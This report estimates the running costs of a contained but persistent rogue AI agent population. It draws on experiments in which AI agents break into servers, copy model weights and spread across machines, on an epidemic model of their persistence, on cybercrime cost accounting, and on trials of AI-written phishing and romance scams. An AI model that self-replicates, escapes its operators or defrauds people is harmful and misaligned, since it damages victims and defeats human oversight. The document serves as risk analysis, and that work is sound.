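# The Running Costs of a Rogue AI Population That Can Be Contained but Not Eradicated

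## What a persistent rogue AI population would be and why it might be impossible to remove

A rogue AI population is a large number of AI agents that run, obtain resources and copy themselves without any person or company controlling them. An agent is a program built around a language model that can take many steps by itself, such as running commands on a computer, filling in web forms, writing to strangers or moving money. Agents might end up uncontrolled because they broke away from whoever was running them, or because somebody released them on purpose, as criminals release computer viruses, and then lost interest or control. As of December 2026, nobody has reported finding such a population on the internet.

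Writers on AI risk usually treat a persistent rogue AI population as a step towards catastrophe. In the milder nuisance scenario, the population does steady harm but stays too weak to threaten society as a whole. Its agents would run scams, break into computers, steal computing power and fill the internet with junk traffic, and people would spend time and money protecting themselves. The annual cost is hard to estimate because there is nothing yet to measure. Any figure has to be inferred from precedents such as ordinary malware and online fraud, or from laboratory experiments.

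The scenario requires both persistence and containment. The population persists if new copies appear as fast as defenders remove old ones, so the count never falls to zero. It is contained if the agents' skill, their computing power and the number of machines they can access all stay low enough for banks, police and IT departments to cope with the harm. Without persistence, the outbreak would end and have a one-time cost instead of a yearly one. Yearly running costs would also no longer be the main worry if containment failed.

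These conditions are in tension, because agents clever enough to evade determined attempts to remove them would probably also be capable of worse things than running scams. The scenario is therefore most believable if removal fails for mundane reasons, such as owners who neglect their machines and never check them.

### How each kind of agent could be shut down

The difficulty of removing a rogue AI agent depends first on where its language model runs. The lightest kind of agent consists of a few text files containing its instructions, goals, notes and passwords, plus freely available software that sends them to a model in somebody else's data centre. It can copy itself just by copying the files. But each step it takes requires a request to a model provider, which somebody pays for or the agent charges to a stolen account, and the provider can close that account. The agent can then try another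 account or another provider, so the companies with capable models would have to act together to cut it off, which is manageable while there are few of them.

The heavier kind carries its own model. It copies the weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and runs them on whatever machine it has reached. The model has to be either stolen or open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its files. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents of this kind built at Palisade Research, a group that tests dangerous AI capabilities. In most of the successful runs, the agent copied the weights straight from one machine to the next, about 119 gigabytes for the largest model, and the new copy then needed nothing from outside. In some, the agent instead downloaded the same model from Hugging Face, a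 public library of AI models. Removing the model from the library would slow only the agents that download it. No provider can switch off an AI that runs its own copy of a model, so defenders have to find and clean every copy, one machine at a time.

Rented computers fall somewhere in between. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described the case in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An agent could run on a cloud company's computers, either paying for its own account or using the account of a customer who doesn't know it is there. The cloud company could shut the agent down, but only if it knew which account the agent was using.

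### The arithmetic of a population in balance

Epidemiologists call a disease endemic when it is permanently present at a roughly stable level, because new infections balance recoveries. The same arithmetic works for infected computers, and its simplest version fits on one line:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − cI

Here N is the number of vulnerable devices and I is the number infected. The constant b is the number of devices that one infected device would infect per day if all the others were clean, and c is the fraction of infected devices that owners or defenders clean each day. The first term is the number of new infections per day. Each infected device causes fewer of them as I rises, because more of its attempts reach devices that are already infected. The second term is the number of devices cleaned per day. A cleaned device can be infected again, because wiping it does not repair the flaw that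 let the agent in.

While infections are rare, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows at the rate b − c. If c is larger than b, the population shrinks and dies out. If b is larger, the population grows until new infections equal clean-ups, b(1 − I/N) = c, and then stays at I/N = 1 − c/b.

Some illustrative numbers show how this behaves. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, expect that a population of small models on household devices would double in a matter of days. Suppose it doubles every five days while owners clean their devices after 30 days on average. Then c is 1/30, or 0.033 a day, and the growth rate b − c is ln 2 divided by 5, or 0.139, which makes b about 0.172. Keep b there and vary only the speed of cleaning:

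| Average time until a device is cleaned | c (per day) | Share of the vulnerable pool infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.003 | 98% |
| 30 days | 0.033 | 81% |
| 10 days | 0.100 | 42% |
| 6 days | 0.167 | 3% |
| 5 days | 0.200 | none: the population dies out |

None of these rows is a forecast. If the five-day doubling described spread without any cleaning, b would be 0.139, the infected share with a 30-day cleaning time would be 76%, and the population would die out once cleaning took less than about seven days. Changing such assumptions moves the threshold, which is 5.8 days in the table, but does not remove it. Cleaning three times as fast, in 10 days instead of 30, only halves the infected share. Going from six days to five eliminates the population, but slowly. Once infections were rare, their number would halve about every 25 days, so a million infected devices would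 take more than a year to reach zero.

For comparison, Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies, which have security staff, just to detect an intruder. The equation also understates the defenders' difficulty in one respect, because it treats every device as equally likely to be cleaned. In reality, a small group of neglected devices could sustain an infection even if the average owner cleaned theirs quickly. The equation also holds b, c and N constant, though both sides would try to change them.

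The Conficker worm shows how slow it can be to clean infected computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. Conficker began to spread among Windows machines in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it first used. Later versions also spread through weak passwords and infected USB drives. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of hijacked devices used together without their owners' knowledge. A coalition of companies and researchers cut off the worm's makers by taking over the internet addresses where the machines checked for instructions. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten, 2015) measured the clean-up using the traffic that still arrived at those addresses. Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected, even though the attackers had abandoned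 the botnet. Several governments had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, with no visible effect. Infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running the ageing Windows XP.

Conficker, a worm with no intelligence, no owner and a few fixed methods of entry, outlasted an organised campaign against it. This is strong evidence for the dull kind of persistence but weaker evidence for a true endemic balance, because the number of infections was slowly falling throughout. The worm had also been disarmed, so there was little reason to hurry, and Asghari and his co-authors thought some internet providers may have judged it too small a threat to act on. Rogue agents would get more attention if they emptied the bank accounts of people whose machines they had infected.

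### How far the capability has come

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting a model up on new computers and staying there. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. Nobody ran the parts as one continuous sequence. The institute's overall measure of self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but no model spontaneously tried to replicate in its tests.

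By May 2026 Air and colleagues had combined the steps in one test, in which an agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its software to it, start the model and get an answer from it. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), excluding runs in which it refused. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Claude's weights are not public, so it installed a Qwen model instead. The 81% therefore measures its skill at breaking in and setting up a model, not an ability to copy itself. The team also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada and then left it alone. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes it had spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next target.

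The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the prompt specified where to look. Each also had the expensive graphics chips that a model of this size needs, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with these chips that an agent can reach and break into, but they did not test this.

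In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a study led from the University of Toronto, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested their worm on a more mixed network, closer to what a real worm would meet. It had 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. Single attempts often failed, but other copies came back and tried again. The agent found the right flaw in 785 attempts and gained full control in only 346 of them. Most of the failures were due to mistakes in its code.

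Unlike Conficker, this design composes a new attack for each machine, so repairing one flaw closes one route and leaves the others open. On three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, the agent worked from published advisories and took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Repairs would shrink N in the equation more slowly than they do against an ordinary worm. Cheap devices also took part by sending their requests to hijacked machines with graphics chips. If defenders found and cleaned all the machines with graphics chips, the remaining devices would have nothing to run the model on.

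The researchers made this experiment easy for the worm too, planting at least one flaw in every machine and installing no antivirus software or active monitoring. In the main runs they also supplied the language model from a shared pool of chips, though in a separate test the worm set up its own model on a hijacked machine in 22 of 32 tries. The worm's spread was roughly linear at first, whereas the epidemic equation predicts exponential growth, but 33 machines are too few to settle which is right.

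Both experiments relied on data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman tested what could be done without them, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, across them. The model ran, but at only 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that rate, an agent would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up once, according to a Chinese account of the study, 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026). That is about three to six days, so the five-day doubling used above is plausible.

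A second test measured whether a model could spread across a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* reports that it installed a much smaller model, with eight billion parameters, rather than a copy of itself. Small models could do single steps but failed to carry out the whole sequence. They improved when earlier copies left notes for later ones, with success at the set-up task rising from 45% to as much as 84%. Zhou and Freeman extended the past trend in small models and estimated that these models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The trend is based on a general index of capability, which doesn't directly measure success at infecting real devices.

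Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Nolan lists Kurtzer's reasons: the researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Kurtzer is right that the test made the break-in very easy, and Zhou and Freeman themselves call the results an upper bound and write that they do not yet have a full rogue replicator. The objection is weaker for the step they mainly studied, getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware, where a model with nine billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types of device.

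In a small trial of his own, Saxton ran a model with one billion parameters on the 4-gigabyte computer that controls the lights in his house. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than he reads, but then issued a command for a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. The next larger model did not fit in the memory he had to spare. For now, a model that runs quickly on one household device is too error-prone to be good at breaking into other computers, while a more capable one has to be spread over many devices and runs very slowly.

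### Amodei's warning and the computing-power leash

In September 2026, a month before Anthropic published the TV-box study, its chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was extrapolating from an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and he worried about a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable.

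Security experts were mostly skeptical of the claim. *The agents that could take over the internet — or not* (Sabin, 2026) collects several of their replies. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify said the internet is a patchwork of different networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover hard to picture. Greg Notch of Expel called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and said nobody had shown the steps that would lead to it. Others blamed the people running the test. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the agents did what their training rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax.

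Much of this criticism is aimed at the claim about the "entire internet", but the nuisance scenario requires only that the agents be persistent. Misra's point is about how agents escape, and those that escape through somebody's negligence are no easier to remove than those that escape by cunning. Even among Sabin's experts, Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

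Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised the objection that matters most for running costs. He told Sabin that an AI botnet's need for a model and the computing power to run it was "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to keep once it has hijacked devices. If an AI botnet uses a commercial model, the provider can watch it and cut it off, while an attacker who uses an open-weight model has to pay for the computing.

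Guan and colleagues would answer that their worm steals its computing power, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. Theft eases the constraint of running costs but doesn't remove it, because household devices have so little computing power to steal. Kimwolf, an existing botnet made up largely of off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers, had more than two million devices at its peak. 华尔街见闻 reports Zhou and Freeman's calculation that a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with a combined output equal to about 40 H100s, a standard data-centre chip. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, a paying customer could rent the same computing power as two million hijacked devices for around a million dollars a year.

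Agents that needed more would have to target data-centre machines, which are more likely to be monitored. A security expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm, because hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that such large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. Model files are also getting smaller for a given level of skill. In the team's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of runs, while a slightly older Qwen model with more than four times as many parameters needed two chips and succeeded in 19%.

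## How the cost of cybercrime is counted, and why published totals disagree

The money a rogue AI population stole would be only part of its cost. People would also spend hours cleaning their computers, pay for filters and extra checks, and give up services they no longer trusted. Ordinary cybercrime imposes these costs too, and published estimates of the yearly total have differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Some of the disagreement comes from bad data, and some from whether an author counts what criminals earn or what everybody else loses.

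*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) counts these amounts separately. An earlier government-commissioned report by Detica, part of the arms company BAE, had put the cost to Britain at £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of national income. Few experts believed that figure, and the UK Ministry of Defence then asked for the 2012 study.

### The four kinds of cost

Suppose a gang sends emails imitating a bank and empties the accounts of people who type in their passwords. The gang's criminal revenue is everything it takes, before deducting what it spends on servers or helpers. The victims' direct loss is the stolen money plus any other harm caused by that particular theft, such as the time they spend resetting passwords and the trouble an overdrawn account causes. Distress is also a direct loss in principle, but Anderson and colleagues mostly leave it out because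 it is hard to measure.

Indirect losses fall on society because this kind of fraud exists, whether or not any particular email works. For example, some customers refuse to bank online, so the bank has to keep more branches open. Defence costs are the money and effort spent on preventing, detecting and clearing up attacks. They include antivirus software, police work and the annoyance of missing a real message because a filter marked it as spam. Anderson and colleagues class cleaning infected computers as an indirect loss, but classing it as a defence cost would not change the total.

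Added together, the direct losses, the indirect losses and the defence costs make up what Anderson and colleagues call the cost to society. Adding criminal revenue as well would count the stolen money twice. Dividing the cost to society by criminal revenue gives the cost multiplier:

cost multiplier = (direct losses + indirect losses + defence costs) / criminal revenue

With a multiplier of 10, every dollar that criminals earn costs everybody else ten.

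The paper's most striking case is a botnet that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam, or about 370 times as much. A fairer comparison would count only a third of that spending, about $330 million, which lowers the multiplier to about 120. The multiplier falls much further if the full $1 billion is compared with the revenue of the businesses that the spam advertised. These were mostly unlicensed online pharmacies, and Anderson and colleagues put their worldwide revenue at no more than about $288 million that year. Dividing the $1 billion by that figure gives about 3.5, so a multiplier is meaningless unless it is clear whose revenue it uses.

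The multiplier is also an average. A company pays the same for its spam filter whether it receives a thousand junk messages a day or two thousand, so doubling the criminals' revenue would not double the defence bill. If a rogue AI population earned $100 million a year, a multiplier of 120 would imply a cost of $12 billion, but the world already spends much of that money, so the added cost could be far smaller. It could also be larger if the new attacks got past existing defences and everybody had to replace them.

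### What the studies of 2012 and 2019 found

Anderson and colleagues sorted crimes by how much they depend on the internet. Tax and welfare fraud are old crimes that people now commit through online forms. Card fraud is also old, but the internet has changed how it works. Other crimes, such as selling fake antivirus software, exist only because of the internet. The table shows totals of the paper's worldwide cost estimates, in billions of dollars a year.

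| Type of crime | Taken by criminals or lost by victims | Lost through mistrust | Defence and clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crimes, such as phishing and fake antivirus | 2.5 | no figure | 1.0 |
| Payment card fraud | 9.2 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Hijacking of company telephone systems | 5.0 | no figure | no figure |
| Botnets and other tools that many crimes share | less than 0.01 | no figure | 24.8 |
| Tax and welfare fraud | 150 | no figure | no figure |

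The paper itself has no such totals, because Anderson and colleagues feared that people would quote them without the caveats. Many of the worldwide figures are British figures multiplied by about 20, since Britain accounts for about 5% of the world's economy. The sums are accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

They do fit the paper's main conclusion that the indirect and defence costs of new crimes are at least ten times what the criminals earn. But that factor of ten depends heavily on two rough guesses of $10 billion each, one for computer users' clean-up costs and one for companies' general defences. The guess for users starts from an American consumer survey whose reliability Anderson and colleagues call highly questionable. The calculation also counts all spending on antivirus software as a cost of the new crimes, although the same software helps prevent card fraud.

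For card fraud, the multiplier from the table is about 4.5. Most of that comes from the $30 billion lost through mistrust, an estimate based partly on the assumption that competent online shops turn away 2% of valid orders for fear of fraud. For tax and welfare fraud, defences cost much less than the fraudsters take, so the multiplier is not far above 1.

Most of the team repeated the exercise seven years later, and the costs per person had hardly changed. According to *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), tax and welfare fraud cost the typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year, payment fraud tens of dollars, and the new computer crimes tens of cents. Defending against botnets and similar tools cost tens of dollars. By then, victim surveys had confirmed the team's earlier guess that about half of all property crime was online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value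 but fallen slightly as a share of all payments.

Individual types of crime changed much more than the averages. Clayton (2019), a co-author, reported in the talk *Plus Ça Change* that fake antivirus had almost disappeared while fake technical support was growing fast. Losses from hijacked telephone systems had fallen from $4.96 billion to $3.88 billion as calls became cheaper. Fraudsters had learned to pose by email as a company's boss or supplier and redirect its payments. Victims reported $226 million of these losses to the FBI in 2014 and $1.3 billion in 2018.

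The figure of tens of cents for new crimes soon went out of date. In *Research Redux*, a review for the cyber insurer Coalition, Woods (2023) points out that the 2019 study's data on ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) stopped in 2017 at the latest. Insurance claims for ransomware later ran into billions of dollars. Woods calculates that $10 billion of ransomware losses would be just under $1.30 per person worldwide, which is still small but several times the 2019 figure for all new crimes together. Stable past averages are therefore weak evidence about a new kind of attack.

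### When stolen money is a loss to society

If a thief takes $1,000, the victim is $1,000 poorer and the thief is $1,000 richer. Economists call this a transfer, because the world still has the same goods. The world does lose the time the victim spends dealing with the theft, the work the thief could have done instead, and the cost of everybody's locks. Anderson and colleagues count the whole $1,000 as a cost to society and leave out the thief's gain. This is the right way to measure the burden on law-abiding people, and so to judge whether they would put up with it. An estimate of how much crime reduces the world's output should exclude the transfer.

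The amount a criminal takes can be much smaller than the total cost of the crime. In British government figures that the 2012 paper cites, the average robber takes £109, while medical treatment, lost output and distress cost another £4,542.

Some apparent losses are income for other legitimate businesses. In 2010, 14% of British consumers said that security worries had kept them from buying online. Most of the missing online sales went to ordinary shops, so Anderson and colleagues counted only what shoppers lost because they could not search and compare as easily, perhaps $700 million a year. They were similarly cautious about music piracy, citing a Dutch government study in which consumers gained two dollars' worth of music for every dollar the industry lost.

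Money stolen by a rogue AI agent would be harder to treat as a mere transfer than money stolen by a person, because no person enjoys what the agent buys. If the agent spends $1,000 on renting chips, the cloud company receives the money but uses up electricity and machine time that could have served another customer. The company keeps its profit, but the world has lost most of the $1,000. To the extent that agents spend stolen money on running themselves, victims' losses measure both the burden on people and the resources wasted.

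### How a few answers can dominate a survey

Many loss estimates come from asking a sample of people what they lost and scaling up the answers. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that this method is close to useless for cybercrime.

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate losses for a population of 200 million, so each dollar reported adds $200,000 to the national estimate. Twenty of the 1,000 say they were defrauded. Nineteen lost $200 each, and the twentieth claims to have lost $50,000. The nineteen add $760 million to the estimate and the one adds $10 billion. If the twentieth person's true loss was $5,000, the estimate should have been about $1.8 billion instead of $10.8 billion. Underreporting by the other nineteen could not offset this error, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Even if all nineteen forgot their losses, the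 estimate would fall by only $760 million.

When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed about 4,900 people on identity theft in 2006, it threw out two implausible answers. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of $15.6 billion. The FTC's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, and Florêncio and Herley doubt that identity theft fell by two thirds and then more than tripled.

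Rare crimes make the problem worse. If 1% of people were victims and another 1% falsely say they were, half of the reported cases could be invented. Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the average loss with the median, the amount that half of victims lost more than and half lost less than. In a 2007 survey of phishing victims by the research firm Gartner, the average was $857 and the median $200, which shows that a few large answers supplied most of the total. Florêncio and Herley would discard any survey that doesn't report how concentrated the losses are.

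The true losses may still be large, because fraud losses are concentrated among a few victims. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 6% of the Americans aged 60 and over who complained to the FTC that year reported losing $100,000 or more, and they accounted for 70% of the money lost by that group. A survey of 1,000 people will usually miss such victims, making its total too low. Florêncio and Herley illustrate the problem with American wealth. The richest 0.01% of households hold about 11% of it, but nine out of ten surveys of that size would not reach any of them.

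Even careful surveys disagree about losses. Clayton cites one of six European countries that found losses of about €10 per person per year, and an Australian one that suggested hundreds of dollars. The finding that protection costs more than the crimes themselves is more robust. *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime* (2016), which used representative samples in six European countries, found that spending on prevention far exceeded victims' losses, and that victims lost time more than money. This supports Anderson and colleagues, who used a different kind of data.

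### Adjusting for fraud that nobody reports

Complaint totals, by contrast, are too low, because most victims never complain. Older Americans reported losing $3 billion to fraud in 2025. The FTC estimates that they lost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, depending on the method, according to Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*. That is about 4.5 to 40 times the reported amount. The FTC says the scale of under-reporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood."

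A rough calculation, which is not the FTC's method, shows how much the total depends on the assumed reporting rate for large losses. If victims report one dollar in every 40 they lose, whatever the size of the loss, the reported $3 billion becomes $120 billion, close to the top of the FTC's range. If instead everybody who lost $100,000 or more reported it, and the one-in-40 rate applies only to smaller losses, the large losses stay at $2.1 billion and the smaller ones grow from $0.9 billion to $36 billion. The total is then about $38 billion, about two thirds lower.

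People who quote such ranges often drop the lower end. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports the FTC's estimate that fraud could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Americans for Financial Reform's *As Trump Administration Dismantles CFPB, Consumers Face Rising Scams* gives the same figure as the FTC's estimate of what Americans lost, without saying it is an upper limit. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* instead gives a single figure of $148.2 billion for 2025, calculated by multiplying all losses reported to the FBI by 7.1. This method assumes that a $50 loss is as likely to go unreported as a $500,000 loss.

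### Where the trillion dollars came from

The claim that cybercrime costs a trillion dollars a year goes back at least to 2009, when McAfee, which sells antivirus software, extrapolated that figure from a much smaller base. In March of that year Edward Amoroso, the security chief of the telephone company AT&T, told a US Senate committee that cybercrime *revenues* were about $1 trillion, as Florêncio and Herley note. That is a much bolder claim, because it means that criminals took in the whole trillion. The 2012 estimates for new crimes imply earnings about 400 times smaller. Many people still repeated the number, including President Obama, according to *Sizing Cybercrime* (Cobb, 2015).

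McAfee later produced another trillion-dollar estimate with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Dark Reading's *Global cybercrime losses cross $1 trillion mark* gives it as more than $1 trillion for 2019, up from about $600 billion in a study the year before. The Internet Society (2019), a nonprofit, put losses from cyber incidents in 2018 at $45 billion.

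Published totals disagree partly because they count different things. McAfee's *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime* includes missed opportunities, idle computers, damaged brands, stolen business secrets and low staff morale. Companies do suffer from all of these, but nobody can observe most of them directly, and some are transfers between companies. For example, a customer who leaves a hacked shop usually buys from a competitor.

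Estimates of losses from stolen secrets are especially likely to inflate a total. Detica's £27 billion estimate for Britain included £21 billion in losses to companies, largely from industrial espionage and the theft of intellectual property. Anderson and colleagues found no obvious foundation for the espionage figures and left espionage and extortion out of their own table. This avoids an invented number but makes their estimates too low by whatever these crimes really cost.

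A narrow definition can shrink a total just as much. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021) cites an estimate of up to A$937 million for hacking, ransomware and similar attacks by organised criminals in 2016–17. The estimate is deliberately low, to avoid including losses already counted under other crimes. That is about A$40 per Australian, compared with hundreds of dollars in the survey that Clayton cites.

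### Which sources to trust

The main kinds of source, from most to least reliable, are:

1. Criminals' own records. Researchers who got hold of the databases of three fake-antivirus gangs could work out that the gangs earned $97 million a year between them. Such records measure criminal revenue well, though only for gangs whose files leak.
2. Losses in the books of banks and card companies. They are too low when a bank makes the customer or the shop bear the loss. Companies' early statements deserve less trust: the chipmaker TSMC first put its losses from one attack at $255 million and later cut the figure to $84 million.
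3. Sales of security products, as a measure of defence costs. Anderson and colleagues estimated the market for card terminals at $2.4 billion from the sales and market share of one manufacturer. The hard part is deciding how much of the price pays for security.
4. Complaints to police and regulators. The amounts are unverified and most victims are missing, but an exaggerated complaint adds only its own amount to the total. These figures are best used as a lower limit.
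5. Large random surveys that publish medians and check extreme answers. They reach victims who never complain, but scaling up magnifies every error.
6. Complaint totals multiplied to allow for under-reporting. The result depends mainly on the multiplier, and the evidence for that is thinnest for the largest losses.
7. Worldwide totals from companies that sell security. Florêncio and Herley's rule for surveys, to give no weight to any that does not disclose its method, would rule out many of these.

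## Scams that need no human labour

Sending a million scam emails costs a criminal almost nothing, but until recently a person had to talk to everyone who answered. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) cites an estimate by United Nations investigators that hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers had been forced to run online scams from compounds in South-East Asia and elsewhere. AI agents could hold the same conversations without food, sleep or wages, so fraud is an obvious way for a rogue AI population to earn money. Its income would depend on how many more people become worth defrauding when conversations cost less, and on what happens once a victim agrees to pay.

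### Why scammers put most people off

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats the scammer as a business that has to sort its targets. Only a few people would eventually pay, the scammer cannot reliably identify them beforehand, and every conversation with anyone else is a loss.

Suppose a conversation costs w, a victim who pays hands over G, and p is the chance that a particular person pays. The conversation is worth starting if

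p × G > w

If a successful scam brings in $200 and each conversation costs $20 in human labour, more than 10% of targets must pay for the scam to make a profit. If an AI conversation costs $0.20, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Herley writes the condition as d > C/(G + C), where d is the share of people who would pay, C is the cost of an attempt and G is the gain after deducting that cost. With C = $20 and G = $180, the threshold is again 10%.

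Hardly any population contains one willing victim in ten, so a human scammer has to find a group that does. Herley uses this to explain why advance-fee emails, which promise a fortune in return for a small payment, so often mention Nigeria. On a website that collects these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country, although the senders could have chosen a less suspicious country, such as Switzerland. Most readers recognise the Nigerian story and delete the email. Herley argues that this helps the scammer, because the few who answer are unusually gullible. A more believable email would attract more victims, but also many more people who correspond for a while and then back out.

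This filtering protects many people who would have paid. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attempt gains nine times what a failed one costs, and the scammer is fairly good at guessing who will pay. If 10% of people would pay, the scammer profits most by defrauding about 8.2% of the population. If only 1% would pay, that figure falls to 0.34%, so a tenfold drop in potential victims reduces the number defrauded 24-fold.

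Expensive conversations also make fraud risky for the scammer. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds on average, there is a 37% chance that the first thousand all fail. The scammer would then have lost $20,000 at $20 per attempt, or $200 at $0.20 per attempt, without knowing whether the scheme could ever work or had just been unlucky.

The two prices are round numbers, and the human one is probably too high. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports that researching one person and writing a tailored email by hand took about 34 minutes. That work costs $19 at the average American wage the paper uses, but only about $3 at the average Russian wage, which would put the threshold at 1.5%. Forced labour may be cheaper still. The AI price is too high for short chats, since Squire's simulated marketplace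 scams cost about 1.5 cents per conversation, including the simulated buyer's side.

### Who would become worth defrauding

The same condition gives the smallest theft worth attempting.

| Chance that the person pays | Smallest worthwhile theft at $20 a conversation | At $0.20 a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | $2 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $200 |

Poorer people and sceptical people both lose some of their protection when AIs run scams. Somebody with only $50 to lose is worth a human scammer's time only if the chance of success is above 40%, but is worth an AI's time if it is above 0.4%. If a sceptical person has a one-in-200 chance of handing over $200, a human scammer loses an average of $19 on the conversation, while an AI makes 80 cents. Scam letters would probably become more believable, because the sender would no longer need to drive sceptics away.

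Speakers of small languages have also been protected by their small numbers. Herley calculates that if the same potential victims are divided among 20 groups that each need a separate scam, the most profitable strategy reaches 17 times fewer of them, because each group contains too few victims to justify the effort of finding them. Languages divide people similarly, and a fluent AI removes that division. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that attackers have mostly ignored programs with only a few hundred users, and that AI could make those worth attacking too.

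There is little evidence yet that scammers have moved into small languages. Workers from scam compounds told Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 2025) that they used ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, all of which have many millions of speakers.

### What AI scammers have achieved in trials

Heiding and colleagues showed in 2024 that AI could take over the research and writing for phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Their program searched the web for each target, wrote a profile and then wrote an email to match. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Of those who got a fully automated email, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share for ordinary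 phishing emails was 12%. The automated emails cost about four cents each.

The paper also estimates what such emails would earn. Under its middle assumption, 2.35% of clicks lead to a theft, and each theft brings in $136. An automated email is then worth about $1.72, costs five cents and takes a minute of somebody's attention. The expert's email is worth about the same but takes half an hour. An agent with no owner would not need even the minute of human attention. The 2.35% is the weak point because it comes from ordinary online marketing, and the calculation leaves out all the work of turning a click into money.

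A later trial got far fewer clicks. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked, or about one click per 22 emails. These emails came from templates, such as an offer of free coffee, whereas the 2024 program had tailored each email to its recipient. This may explain much of the gap, though the volunteers also differed. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers rated 35 AI-written emails, and seven of the ten most suspicious had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. None of these studies took any money, so they measure only the first step of a fraud.

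In romance-investment scams, a stranger befriends the victim over weeks and then recommends a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues tested how well an AI could win this kind of trust. They had 22 volunteers chat by text for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI. Volunteers reported trusting the AI more, and one called its company "almost addictive". On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

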